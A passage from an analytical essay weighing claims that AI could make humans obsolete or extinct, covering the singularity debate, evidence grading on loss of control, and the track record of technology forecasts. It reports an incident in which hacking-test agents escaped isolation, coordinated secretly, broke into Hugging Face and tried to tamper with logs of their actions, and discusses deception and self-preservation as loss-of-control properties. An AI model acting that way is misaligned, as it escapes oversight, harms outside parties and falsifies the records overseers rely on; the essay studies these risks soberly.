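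Theoretical arguments have the opposite weakness, because they may cover many cases but not the real one. Uuk and colleagues mention a 2021 proof by Alexander Turner and others that, for most reward functions, the best policy for an agent that learns from rewards is to seek power, meaning to keep many options open. But engineers don't pick reward functions at random, and the systems they train may fall well short of the best policy. Anyone who applies the theorem to a real system has to argue that neither difference matters.

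### Grades of possibility

Arguments about the future often stall because one side shows that something is possible and the other replies that it isn't a serious possibility. Both may be right, because there are different grades of possibility. Something is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction, physically possible if no law of nature forbids it, and technically possible if people could build it with methods they have or can foresee. Travelling faster than light is logically possible but, as far as anyone knows, not physically possible. A slower crewed voyage to another star is physically possible, but nobody knows how to build the ship.

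A debate needs a modal standard, a rule about what grade of possibility a claim must reach before it counts. In *Future value change*, the philosopher Jeroen Hopster (2022) proposes one for people trying to anticipate moral change, and it applies just as well to claims about machines. He starts with "real" possibilities, meaning whatever could develop from the actual state of the world at a given time. These change over time, so a far-fetched possibility can become a near one. Because nobody knows the full state of the world, people in practice have to work with "realistic" possibilities, those they judge to be real on the best available knowledge.

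Hopster argues that a realistic possibility needs positive support, such as a well-understood mechanism or a historical precedent. It isn't enough that existing knowledge fails to rule it out. He borrows an example from John Danaher, who imagines a future society that recognises only one good, the pleasure of scratching one's knees. Such a society isn't strictly excluded by anything we know, but we have no positive support for its possibility.

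A possibility can be realistic without being likely. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change called it "highly unlikely" that the Atlantic Gulf Stream would overturn this century, but Hopster thinks this possibility should probably still count as realistic. His standard is for choosing which dangers people should discuss, and it doesn't settle how probable they are. He adds that people who want to guide decisions should look first for the realistic possibilities that would do the most harm.

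The first of the four claims about obsolescence is already true of many tasks. The second has a familiar mechanism, since employers tend to buy whatever does the job more cheaply, and it has partial precedents in trades that machines eliminated. Omohundro and Kulveit et al. both offer mechanisms for the third, though these are not well understood. The fourth, extinction, is harder to support in Hopster's way. Many species have died out, but no tool has ever exterminated its makers, so the support must come from a mechanism, and Joy's essay only sketches one for robots.

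Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith reject a much earlier step in the argument, that human-level AI is possible. According to Hawley (2022), in *WHiP-The Philosophers*, their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* claims that such AI is impossible for mathematical reasons, which no improvement in data, hardware or software could overcome. Their case rests on the mathematics of complex systems. Hawley illustrates it with their reply to Chalmers, who argues that the brain is a machine, that people will before long be able to emulate it, and that the emulation would be a human-level AI. Landgrebe and Smith respond that a living thing is a "driven complex system", which keeps itself going by producing its own energy stores and reproducing. Even in an archaeum, one of the simplest organisms, more than 100,000 biomolecules interact and change one another's properties. They say that no known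 mathematics can model an archaeum well enough to predict or emulate it, let alone a brain.

Even if Landgrebe and Smith are right about the archaeum, an emulated brain might still think in a human way without matching the thoughts of any particular person. Nobody can predict the weather six months ahead, but meteorologists can run a simulation that produces realistic weather. Landgrebe and Smith would answer that even such an emulation requires a model of the laws behind the brain's behaviour, which they think nobody can have.

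A better answer is that engineers don't need to emulate a brain. They built aeroplanes without modelling a bird's metabolism, and chess programs that beat grandmasters without modelling a grandmaster's brain. To rule out machines that work differently from brains, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that the tasks require a living system. That is harder to believe when machines keep succeeding at tasks that once seemed to need a mind, though this record doesn't prove that they will manage the remaining tasks. None of the four claims requires machines to equal people at everything.

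### Thorstad's case against the singularity

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, concedes much more than Landgrebe and Smith do. He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines might come close to human intelligence. But he doubts the next step, often called the singularity hypothesis, in which machines improve themselves so quickly that they soon become many times more intelligent than people.

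This requires very fast growth. At 2 percent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would still take twenty years. Most advocates therefore assume hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising and intelligence becomes infinite at a definite date. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, machine intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

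Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt. One is that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, where "extraordinary" means improbable before considering the evidence. If a reader initially gives a hypothesis a 1 percent chance, evidence that is ten times likelier if the hypothesis is true than if it is false raises that chance to only about 9 percent. This principle explains how to treat an improbable claim but doesn't show that the singularity is one, so the case for doubt depends mostly on the other four reasons.

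Good ideas also become harder to find. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Bottlenecks can limit progress too. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process runs at most ten times faster. There are also physical limits, since chips overheat and factories take years to build. Finally, intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the hardware it runs on. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but hardly anyone would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

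Thorstad then argues that the leading defences of the hypothesis are too weak to overcome these doubts. Chalmers relies on the claim that more intelligent designers always produce proportionately more intelligent designs. His example is Alan Turing, who was only modestly more intelligent than an average person but could design a computer, while the average person could design nothing significant. Thorstad replies that this is one data point from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made.

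Bostrom's defence has an explicit formula:

rate of change of intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort going into the system, and recalcitrance is the effort needed for each unit of improvement. Suppose design effort rises in proportion to the machine's intelligence, *I*. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows at a rate proportional to *I*, which is ordinary exponential growth. Bostrom gets his explosion by assuming that recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, so that the rate is proportional to *I*². He supports this with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and asks the reader to imagine that roughly constant effort produced it. But the effort rose about eighteenfold, which suggests that recalcitrance was rising.

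A commenter on Harris's summary objected that standard economic models produce hyperbolic growth even when ideas get harder to find, provided AI can do most useful work and economic output can pay for more AI. Thorstad answered that he had asked for an argument strong enough to outweigh diminishing returns, and had never called them decisive.

Since then, researchers have tried to measure whether they do. Suppose better software doubles the automated workforce. If the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the larger workforce finishes it in three-quarters of the time, and progress speeds up. If it takes three times as much work, the workforce needs 50% more time, and progress slows. Economists summarise this balance in a number, *r*, which is above 1 in the first case and below 1 in the second. Chan and colleagues report central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas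 of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed the work, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

This is much better evidence than the Turing example, but it depends on both "ifs". The estimates come from past data, so Thorstad can repeat his objection that growth at one stage is weak evidence of growth many stages later. Chan and colleagues concede that the data are limited and that a shortage of computing power for experiments might prevent an explosion. Also, *r* may not be a single number. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models returns for efficiency and capability separately, and in its model an explosion occurs only if both exceed 1. With returns of 1.5 for efficiency and 0.8 for capability, there would be no explosion.

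Thorstad's argument that better hardware brings only slow gains is also weaker now. He cites work in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess ratings, but a chess rating is a kind of logarithm. Every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so linear gains in rating mean exponential gains in the odds of winning. He also invited his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially. They can now suggest the length of the tasks that AI systems complete, which Chan and colleagues say went from seconds in 2023 to hours or days in AI research. Thorstad could fairly ask whether task length measures intelligence.

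*Rebooting the Singularity*, co-written by Tom Davidson of Forethought Research, separates a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. The weak version is easier to defend and, according to the paper, nearly as worrying for safety. If so, refuting the most explosive forecasts is less reassuring than Thorstad hopes. He is still right that nobody has shown that growth could stay explosive while intelligence increases a thousandfold.

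### What AI systems did in 2025 and 2026

The recent evidence is strongest for the claim that machines do particular tasks better. METR, an organisation that tests how well AI systems work on their own, measures a system's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. This puts very different tasks on a common scale, but a system that fails half the time is not yet reliable enough to do an employee's job.

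The measurement is also least reliable for the most capable systems, because it is limited by the longest task in the test. If that task takes a person two days, the test can't distinguish a system that could manage a week's work from one that could manage a month's. Once a system completes nearly every task, testers can report only a minimum for its ability. Longer tasks are slow to add, because somebody has to spend a month on a task to establish that it takes a month.

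AI companies also publish figures about their own work. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80 percent of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026. These are large changes, but Anthropic sells the AI it is reporting on, and several of the people who wrote the paper work for Anthropic or OpenAI. Chan and colleagues call the reporting across companies "incomplete and uneven" and want outside auditors to have access.

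The share of code that AI writes also doesn't measure its share of the whole job. If every line took equally long to write and AI wrote its 80 percent instantly, people would still have to write the rest, so coding would be at most five times faster. Chan and colleagues also note that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. They judge that the gains from automation are not yet large enough to set off an intelligence explosion.

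None of this shows that human labour is losing its value. An economist would test that by comparing pay and hiring in the occupations most exposed to AI with those in similar but less exposed occupations. The result would still be hard to interpret. Hiring of young programmers might fall because interest rates rose or because companies had hired too many people earlier. It might also rise if cheaper software led customers to order more of it. And a fall in one occupation is weak evidence about labour in general if the same people soon find equally good work elsewhere. The companies that have automated the most still employ thousands of researchers, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that success in tests may not raise productivity at work.

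The evidence about control is more dramatic. In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of roughly 1,200 AI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another. Chan and colleagues describe how agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. Agents also tried to tamper with the transcripts of their actions.

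The agents attacked a real company, which OpenAI had not intended. The incident is therefore good evidence that agents can get past a leading developer's barriers and cooperate in doing so. It is weaker evidence that they seek power for its own sake, since OpenAI had told them to hack things and they may have taken the assignment too far. People also did not permanently lose control, though Chan and colleagues forecast that more capable systems might keep running outside their operators' computers, in networks that are hard to shut down.

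There is almost no evidence for the further step from loss of control to extinction. Chan and colleagues say that loss of control could "potentially" lead to the extinction of humanity, and they cite other works for the argument. Thorstad notes that even if someone deliberately used every existing nuclear weapon to kill as many people as possible, the result would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe. A rogue system that could empty bank accounts or misfire missiles would be terrible, but those abilities would not be enough to destroy humanity. Carlsmith relies on ordinary abilities like these, and Thorstad thinks he has not yet argued in enough detail that they could lead to extinction.

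Biology offers a more plausible route to extinction than robots do. Chan and colleagues observe that AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to manufacture and inject each vaccine. This is close to Joy's worry about things that copy themselves. Still, a virus could kill many people without coming close to killing everybody.

### Grading the evidence for loss of control

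Judgments like these are easy to make and hard to compare, so Uuk and colleagues wrote down a procedure. They reviewed 19 studies that bear on eight properties an AI system might need to escape human control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy itself. Three of them independently scored each study on three kinds of validity, and the majority decided:

- Construct validity asks whether the test measures the property it claims to measure.
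- Content validity asks whether it covers the whole property or only a corner of it.
- External validity asks whether the result would hold outside the laboratory.

Each score is "reasonable", "caution" or "insufficient". If any score is "insufficient", the study's evidence is "speculative", which here means too poor to support a judgment. If no score is "insufficient" and at least two are "reasonable", the verdict is "highly plausible", or "highly implausible" if the study found against the property. Otherwise the verdict is "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible". A further rule combines the studies of each property.

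Carlsmith's argument requires that AI systems can make plans and carry them out on their own, a property that Uuk and colleagues call agency. Three studies from 2025 bear on whether they can. Aengus Lynch and colleagues observed models acting as agents in settings that resembled real use. METR published the other two, one on its time horizons and one comparing horizons across fields.

| Study of agency | Construct | Content | External | Verdict |
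|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lynch and colleagues | Reasonable | Caution | Caution | Weakly plausible |
| METR on time horizons | Caution | Caution | Caution | Weakly plausible |
| METR across fields | Insufficient | Caution | Caution | Speculative |

All three studies support the premise, and the best verdict is "weakly plausible", so that is the verdict on agency. The main reservation is that the tasks were mostly technical and harmless. An agent that can fix a program on its own may or may not be able to manipulate an official or run a laboratory.

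The table also shows how easily the verdict could change. If the reviewers had given Lynch and colleagues one more "reasonable", that study would have become "highly plausible" and, with no evidence against it, so would the premise. Making the premise speculative would take two changes, one in each of the studies that now support it. Uuk and colleagues found the same range when they imagined stricter and more generous reviewers. The reviewers were unanimous on 60 percent of the scores, and most of their disagreements were between neighbouring grades.

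The grades don't measure probability. "Weakly plausible" means that the evidence points towards the property but has serious flaws, and Uuk and colleagues say it doesn't mean the risk is low. They give loss of control the same label overall, but only as a summary, because nobody knows how the eight properties combine. One of their rules looks too lenient, since a study can earn "highly plausible" with only a "caution" for external validity, which is where all the studies are weak. On the other hand, some experiments can't safely be made more realistic, because that would mean, for example, releasing a self-copying system onto the internet.

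The review appeared in October 2026 but covers systems only up to the middle of 2025, so its grades don't reflect the attack on Hugging Face. That incident would score well on realism, but it was an accident without controls, and reviewers would have trouble saying which property it measured.

A more important limit is that Uuk and colleagues consider only systems that actively resist control. They leave out the gradual drift into dependence that worried Kaczynski as well as Kulveit and colleagues, which can happen without a deceptive machine. Evidence about this drift would have to come from institutions. If a tax office let an AI system run its audits for ten years and then tried to go back to human auditors, the attempt would be a better test of dependence than any experiment on deception.

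## Checking how accurate long-range technology forecasts have been

Most of Joy's predictions are too recent to test, but many older forecasts that looked decades ahead in technology can be checked because their dates have passed. If those forecasts usually came true, Joy's confidence would deserve some respect even where his reasons are thin, but if they usually failed, he needed better reasons than he gave.

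### Scoring a forecast

A forecast is easiest to score when it has a date and a condition that anyone can check. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, quotes a forecast from 1972 that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The real figure was about 370, so the forecast was wrong. He also quotes one from 1964 that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Nobody can score that one, because the forecasters didn't say how accurate a weather forecast had to be to count as reliable.

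Forecasts given as probabilities are harder to score. If a forecaster gives an event an 80 percent chance and it doesn't happen, she may still have been right to say 80 percent, so we need to look at many of her forecasts. She is well calibrated if about 80 percent of the events to which she gives an 80 percent chance happen, and likewise for her other probabilities. But calibration isn't enough to judge her by, because, as Muehlhauser points out, anyone can be well calibrated about coin tosses by always saying 50 percent.

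The Brier score also rewards forecasters for committing themselves. It is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For a forecast of 80 percent:

- If the event happens, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- If it doesn't happen, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

A forecaster's overall score is the average over many forecasts, and lower is better. Someone who says 50 percent every time gets 0.25. Overstating confidence worsens the expected score. A person who believes something is 70 percent likely can expect an average of 0.21 by saying so and 0.30 by claiming to be certain.

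An excellent score may just mean that the questions were easy. A forecaster in the Sahara who says every morning that it won't rain will score very well. A fair test therefore compares forecasters with a simple method, such as assuming that nothing will change or that the current trend will continue.

Before considering anyone's reasons, it also helps to ask how often similar predictions have come true. Statisticians call the set of similar cases a reference class. Joy thought a breakthrough in nanotechnology was likely within 20 years. That claim belongs with predictions by engineers, but also with predictions about devices nobody has built, and the two classes may have very different success rates. There is no rule for choosing the right class, so it is best to try several and see how much the answer changes. The record of extinction predictions is less informative than it seems, because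 although every one whose date has passed was wrong, nobody would be here to count one that was right.

### How weak records come to look strong

The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis wrote that 115 of the 147 predictions Kurzweil had made since the 1990s were correct and another 12 were "essentially correct", an accuracy of 86 percent. The software engineer Dan Luu, in *futurist predictions*, graded the Wikipedia list that Diamandis had cited and put its accuracy at 7 percent. Much of the difference comes from how generously the grader reads the predictions. For example, Kurzweil expected robotic leg supports to let paraplegics walk in the early 2000s. A generous grader might accept a prototype, but Luu counted this as a miss because the devices were still not in meaningful use in 2022.

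Luu noticed two habits that inflate such records. Futurists make vague predictions and claim credit for anything that resembles them. They also make many predictions and mention only the successes. Someone who is right 4 percent of the time can make 500 predictions and fill a book with the 20 that came true.

Admirers can be just as generous when they judge a forecast. Some credit the designer Buckminster Fuller with predicting Bitcoin because he said a future accounting system would treat wealth as energy, and producing Bitcoin takes a lot of energy.

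Selective memory can also make forecasters look worse than they were, since people who think long-range forecasting is hopeless tend to list only the embarrassing failures. Strict grading can be unfair too. In 1980, forecasters predicted a world population of 6.35 billion in 2000, and the real figure was about 6.1 billion. A strict grader would mark that prediction false, even though it was close enough to be useful for planning food supplies.

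### Two verdicts on the futurists

Luu took his futurists from a Wikipedia list, so that he couldn't choose them for being right or wrong, and graded their predictions as written. Many were too vague or too distant to grade. Of the predictions he could grade, the physicist Michio Kaku got 3 percent of his right, Kurzweil 7 percent and Patrick Dixon 10 percent. Kurzweil's few successes were mostly dull, such as the continued spread of cochlear implants, and had little to do with his theory of accelerating progress.

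For contrast, Luu looked at some people he remembered as good predictors. The programmer Steve Yegge got about half of his nine predictions from 2004 right, though most looked only five to ten years ahead. Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his bets, mainly by betting against other people's wild claims. Luu thinks accurate predictors know their subject deeply and study their own mistakes, while poor ones apply one big idea to everything. He admits that choosing people from memory may have biased this comparison. By Luu's criteria, Joy is a mixed case, since he knew chips very well but took most of his ideas about robots from Kurzweil and Moravec.

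Holden Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, reached a much kinder verdict. He wanted to study people who had thought about the future but weren't famous for predicting it correctly, so he chose the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. At his request, Arb Research searched about a third of their nonfiction for predictions and scored what it found. These are the results for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead:

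| Author | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right without the unclear cases | Share right if unclear cases count as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky uses the higher percentages. Luu objects that near misses should count as misses, which would put the fair figure somewhere between the last two columns. He also complains that Arb marked some passages as correct predictions when they were not predictions, including a series of questions about what computers might do to professional sport. But he concedes that all three writers did much better than the futurists on his own list.

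The predictions in these totals varied widely in difficulty. In 1964, Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would use the screens of their phones to study documents and read passages from books, which was far from obvious. He also predicted, wrongly, that cars would hover a foot or two above the road. Among the predictions that Arb rated difficult and could settle, Asimov was right on 10 of 21 and Heinlein on 1 of 17. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb had to estimate their time horizons. Only 18 were technical, difficult, and clearly right or wrong, and also had a clear date. Of these, 11 were right, but a sample of 18 is too small to support a general verdict on long-range forecasting.

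A better-known case is *The Year 2000*, by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. A later study judged about 45 percent of its forecasts accurate. Muehlhauser believes that Kahn and Wiener were 90 to 95 percent confident, which would give them a Brier score of 0.45 to 0.50, about twice as bad as saying 50 percent every time. In reply, Karnofsky makes the good point that they could be badly overconfident and still know something useful about the future. If they had said 45 percent, they would not have been overconfident, and a 45 percent chance of something important is worth knowing about.

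That is why Luu and Karnofsky can disagree about similar records. The low scores Luu gave futurists are a reason not to accept their predictions without checking. Karnofsky's figures suggest that thoughtful people can do better than guess, but he acknowledges that he has no measure of how well an ordinary educated person would have done on the same questions.

### Predictions of human-level AI

Joy's expectation that an intelligent robot might be possible by 2030 also belongs to a narrower class of forecasts, those about when AI will arrive. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) studied 95 of these in *How We're Predicting AI*. The most common answer was 15 to 25 years away. That is a bad sign, because if people keep giving the same answer as the decades pass, most of them must be wrong. They also reported that the experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts.

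This second result was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that Armstrong and Sotala's data did not divide people into experts and non-experts. They had apparently misread a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority or on something else, such as a model. As a result, Kurzweil and Moravec were each counted as both an expert and a non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

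Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by profession. Among researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as versatile as a person, 54 percent of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead. The figure was 47 percent for futurists, 27 percent for other AI researchers and 13 percent for everyone else. The data are sparse, but the groups no longer look alike. People who expect AGI soon are probably more likely to choose a career building it, so AGI researchers' optimism may not come from knowing more.

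Public predictions may be misleading for a similar reason, since someone who expects nothing dramatic has little reason to publish a date. The known public predictions of human-level AI from before 1980 were too early. But most computer scientists in a 1970s survey, which covered about ten times as many people, apparently expected it after 2014.

Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined five cases closely, including the plans for the 1956 Dartmouth conference that founded the field, Kurzweil's predictions, and Omohundro's argument about AI systems that seek resources. They concluded that experts are generally overconfident and that explicit models do better than expert judgment. Five famous cases can show how experts go wrong, but not how often. The conclusion about models still counts against Joy's argument, which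 includes no model of how computing power turns into intelligence.

### Why there is so little good evidence

Muehlhauser looked for a study that had checked a large and varied set of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and that avoided the problems described above, but he couldn't find one. Most forecasters had not stated how confident they were, and few seem to have had much incentive to be accurate, since hardly anyone planned to check their forecasts later. Even precise forecasts are sometimes impossible to check. One from 1967 predicted the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the available sources disagreed, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

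A few studies have systematically checked the accuracy of long-range technology forecasts. Fye and colleagues (2013), whose data collection Mullins had described a year earlier, concluded that long-term forecasts succeed less often than random guesses. Muehlhauser is not convinced by their model of a random guess. Someone guessing at random among three possible answers would be right a third of the time, but there is no obvious way to define a random guess about whether factories will use robots by 2000. He paid for a follow-up study restricted to long-range forecasts and found its results hard to learn from too. He thinks Kott and Perconti's study (2018) also has many of these problems. Karnofsky mentions two studies with overall accuracy rates of 76 and 37 percent, but says such figures are hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the predictions were.

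The psychologist Philip Tetlock designed his study of political experts much better. He gave them precise questions with a fixed set of answers, such as whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same, so he could compare their accuracy with random guessing. His often-cited finding is that expert accuracy fell towards chance after about five years, but Muehlhauser notes that the fall was smaller than he had assumed, and that Tetlock's 2005 book covered few forecasts longer than five years. None of the 25-year forecasts had come due by then. The 2005 results are therefore weak evidence that nobody can forecast technology 30 years ahead, and they give no reason to think Joy could. Tetlock and colleagues published further evidence on the long-range forecasts in 2023.

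### What experts and superforecasters expect

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, usually about events no more than two years away. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave human extinction by 2100 a 6 percent chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 1 percent. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 20 and 9 percent. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

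The organisers hoped that argument would bring the groups together, and they offered money for persuading others. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side moved the other much in four months of discussion. People who rated the risk from AI as high also tended to rate the risks from pandemics and nuclear war as high, which suggests that some of the disagreement came from a general sense of how dangerous the world is rather than from knowledge of any one technology.

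There are reasons to be cautious about both medians. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risks unusually seriously, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Half of the experts also dropped out before the end. The wording of the question may also matter a great deal. In a separate survey, members of the public who answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, gave extinction risks about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. A member of the Institute's staff thought this would have affected the tournament less, because experts had already formed opinions and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but the effect in the survey was so large that even a small fraction of it could change the estimates considerably.

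Both medians are well below the 30 percent that Joy cites from John Leslie. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Joy gives Leslie's estimate without a time limit, and the risk over many centuries should be higher than the risk up to 2100.

### What the surprises about AI show

By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. Four of the questions concerned tests of AI, three of them written tests for language models and the fourth the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students:

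| Result | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These results are between two and four times as likely on the experts' numbers as on the superforecasters'. Multiplying the ratios between the two columns gives a factor of about 65, but that treats the four questions as independent. Their results are largely due to the same surprise, that language models improved faster than people expected, so we should count it only once.

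Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters predicted $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. Experts may expect more progress than superforecasters do, which would explain why they were more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

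Individuals in both groups easily beat educated members of the public, but they did not beat either of two simple rules, assuming no change or extending the current trend. The medians of the participants' forecasts were a good deal more accurate than individual forecasts. This is a reason to trust the median forecast of a large group over any single forecaster, including Joy, though even the medians did not clearly beat extending the trend.

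The superforecasters' error about AI does not prove that they were wrong about extinction, but it counts against their estimate to some degree, because anyone who expects powerful AI to arrive late, or never, will expect less danger from it this century. Their median estimate for extinction caused by AI was 0.38 percent. When they assumed that AGI or something equally transformative would exist by 2070, it more than quadrupled, to above 1.5 percent, which is still far below Joy's 30 percent.

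The rest of their estimate depends on what would happen after such systems existed, and a score on a mathematics test gives almost no evidence about that. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-range questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so we can't choose between the 1 percent and 6 percent estimates based on who forecast more accurately up to 2025.

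Even waiting until 2100 would hardly show whose forecasts of human extinction by then were better. If humanity survives, a forecast of 1 percent will get a Brier score of 0.0001, and a forecast of 6 percent will get 0.0036. Being slightly too cautious about next week's weather can worsen a forecaster's score by more than that difference.

### Joy's own predictions

Joy made several predictions with dates, and some of the dates have passed.

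| Joy's claim in 2000 | Due | Result by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular electronics will become enormously lucrative. | 2010 | Wrong |
| The breakthrough that makes assemblers possible is "quite likely". | 2020 | Did not happen |
| Machines will be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. | 2030 | On schedule by one measure, behind by another |
| An intelligent robot will be possible. | 2030 | Not yet due, and hard to score |

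Manufacturers still print transistors on silicon, and molecular electronics has not become a large business. Nobody has made an assembler, a machine that would build almost any product molecule by molecule. If "quite likely" meant 75 percent, Joy's Brier score for the assembler prediction is 0.56.

Joy had previously decided, after talking to physicists, that nanotechnology might not work, or at least not soon. He changed his mind in the summer of 1999, when the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics had become practical. So far, his earlier view has been more accurate.

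The prediction about computing power is harder to judge. A millionfold increase in thirty years means doubling every eighteen months, so by now machines should be about 200,000 times as powerful as in 2000. A fast desktop computer of that time could do at most a few billion calculations a second. The best graphics cards for home computers now do around 100 trillion, only tens of thousands of times as many. But they can do more than a quadrillion of the low-precision calculations that AI programs use, and by that measure computers have improved faster than Joy predicted. He didn't say what he meant by "powerful", so either measure is defensible. Luu would probably judge the prediction more harshly, since he recalls that undergraduate courses around 2000 already taught that computers would soon stop getting faster at the old rate.

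Joy's claim about robots has the same defect as the old forecast about reliable weather reports. If a laboratory demonstrates a robot in 2030 that can hold a good conversation and fold laundry, Joy's admirers will say he was right, and his critics will say there is still no robot species. AI has advanced faster than most forecasters expected, which makes his date look better than it did ten years ago. But the advance did not come through molecular electronics, so even if an intelligent robot appears by 2030, as he predicted, he will have been wrong about how it would happen.

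### How far a record should move a reader

A forecaster's record should change how much weight we give his predictions. Suppose a reader thinks Joy is equally likely to be a good forecaster, whose bold predictions come true half the time, or a poor one, who is right only 10 percent of the time. Before checking his record, she should give his next bold prediction a 30 percent chance of coming true. Two failures have a probability of 0.25 if he is good and 0.81 if he is poor, so after seeing them she should be only about 24 percent confident that he is good and give his next prediction about a 19 percent chance. This calculation treats the failures as independent, but both came from trusting the news about molecular electronics. It is fairer to count them as little more than one failure, and a single failure lowers the chance from 30 to about 24 percent.

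That change is modest, and it applies only to claims like the ones that failed. Joy's record is useful for judging his dates for new technology. It is much less useful for judging whether robots would compete with people for resources or whether governments would protect the losers, because he made no dated predictions about either. He also never gave his own probability for extinction, so we can't score his accuracy on the central question.

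A good record has similar limits. Superforecasters have earned some trust on questions that close within a year or two, such as whether a treaty will pass by next summer. Nobody has a record of forecasting events eighty years ahead, so the superforecasters' 1 percent estimate and the experts' 6 percent estimate deserve attention mostly for the reasons behind them.

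## Asking what evidence would count against the claim

One way to test a forecaster's reasons is to ask what would change his mind. If he can't name anything that would make him less confident that robots will replace humanity, nothing he sees should make him more confident either.

### Why a claim that fits everything gains nothing

An observation supports a claim if it is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false. Statisticians call these two probabilities likelihoods, and their ratio determines how much the observation should change our confidence in the claim. Suppose a villager says that a spirit controls the local weather, bringing rain when it is sad and dry days when it is happy. It rains there on 30 percent of days, so rain tomorrow has a probability of 30 percent whether or not the spirit exists, and the ratio is 1. Someone who gave the spirit a 1 percent chance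 of existing in January should still give it 1 percent in December, however many wet and dry days the villager has explained.

If he says instead that the spirit makes it rain every Sunday, one dry Sunday would refute him, but each wet one would multiply the odds that he is right by 1 / 0.3, or more than three.

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a claim is scientific only if some observation could refute it. Many forecasts fail that test. "Machines will one day replace us" has no deadline, so no amount of waiting can refute it, and a forecast that gives the event a 30 percent chance by 2050 is compatible with either outcome. Comparing likelihoods is more useful here because it measures how strongly an outcome favours one forecast over another. If the event hasn't happened by 2050, a forecaster who said 30 percent gave that outcome a 70 percent chance, and one who said 3 percent gave it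 97 percent, so the outcome favours the second forecaster by a factor of about 1.4.

### Why a claim may have escaped refutation

Some claims cannot be tested. Bertrand Russell's example was that the world began five minutes ago, complete with our memories of an earlier past. It may be true, but no observation could make it more or less probable.

Other claims can't be tested yet but could be later. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and physicists first detected them in 2015. In the meantime, they tested other consequences of the same theory, such as the bending of starlight by the sun. Similarly, nobody can yet observe a machine far more capable than people, but a good theory of how it would behave should imply something about the weaker machines that already exist.

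A third possibility is that people have tested the claim and its defenders have explained away the results. This is sometimes reasonable. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers proposed an unseen planet instead of giving up Newton's laws, and in 1846 they found Neptune. They tried the same explanation for Mercury's odd orbit and named the missing planet Vulcan, but no such planet exists. Both explanations were reasonable because astronomers could use them to work out where to look for the planet.

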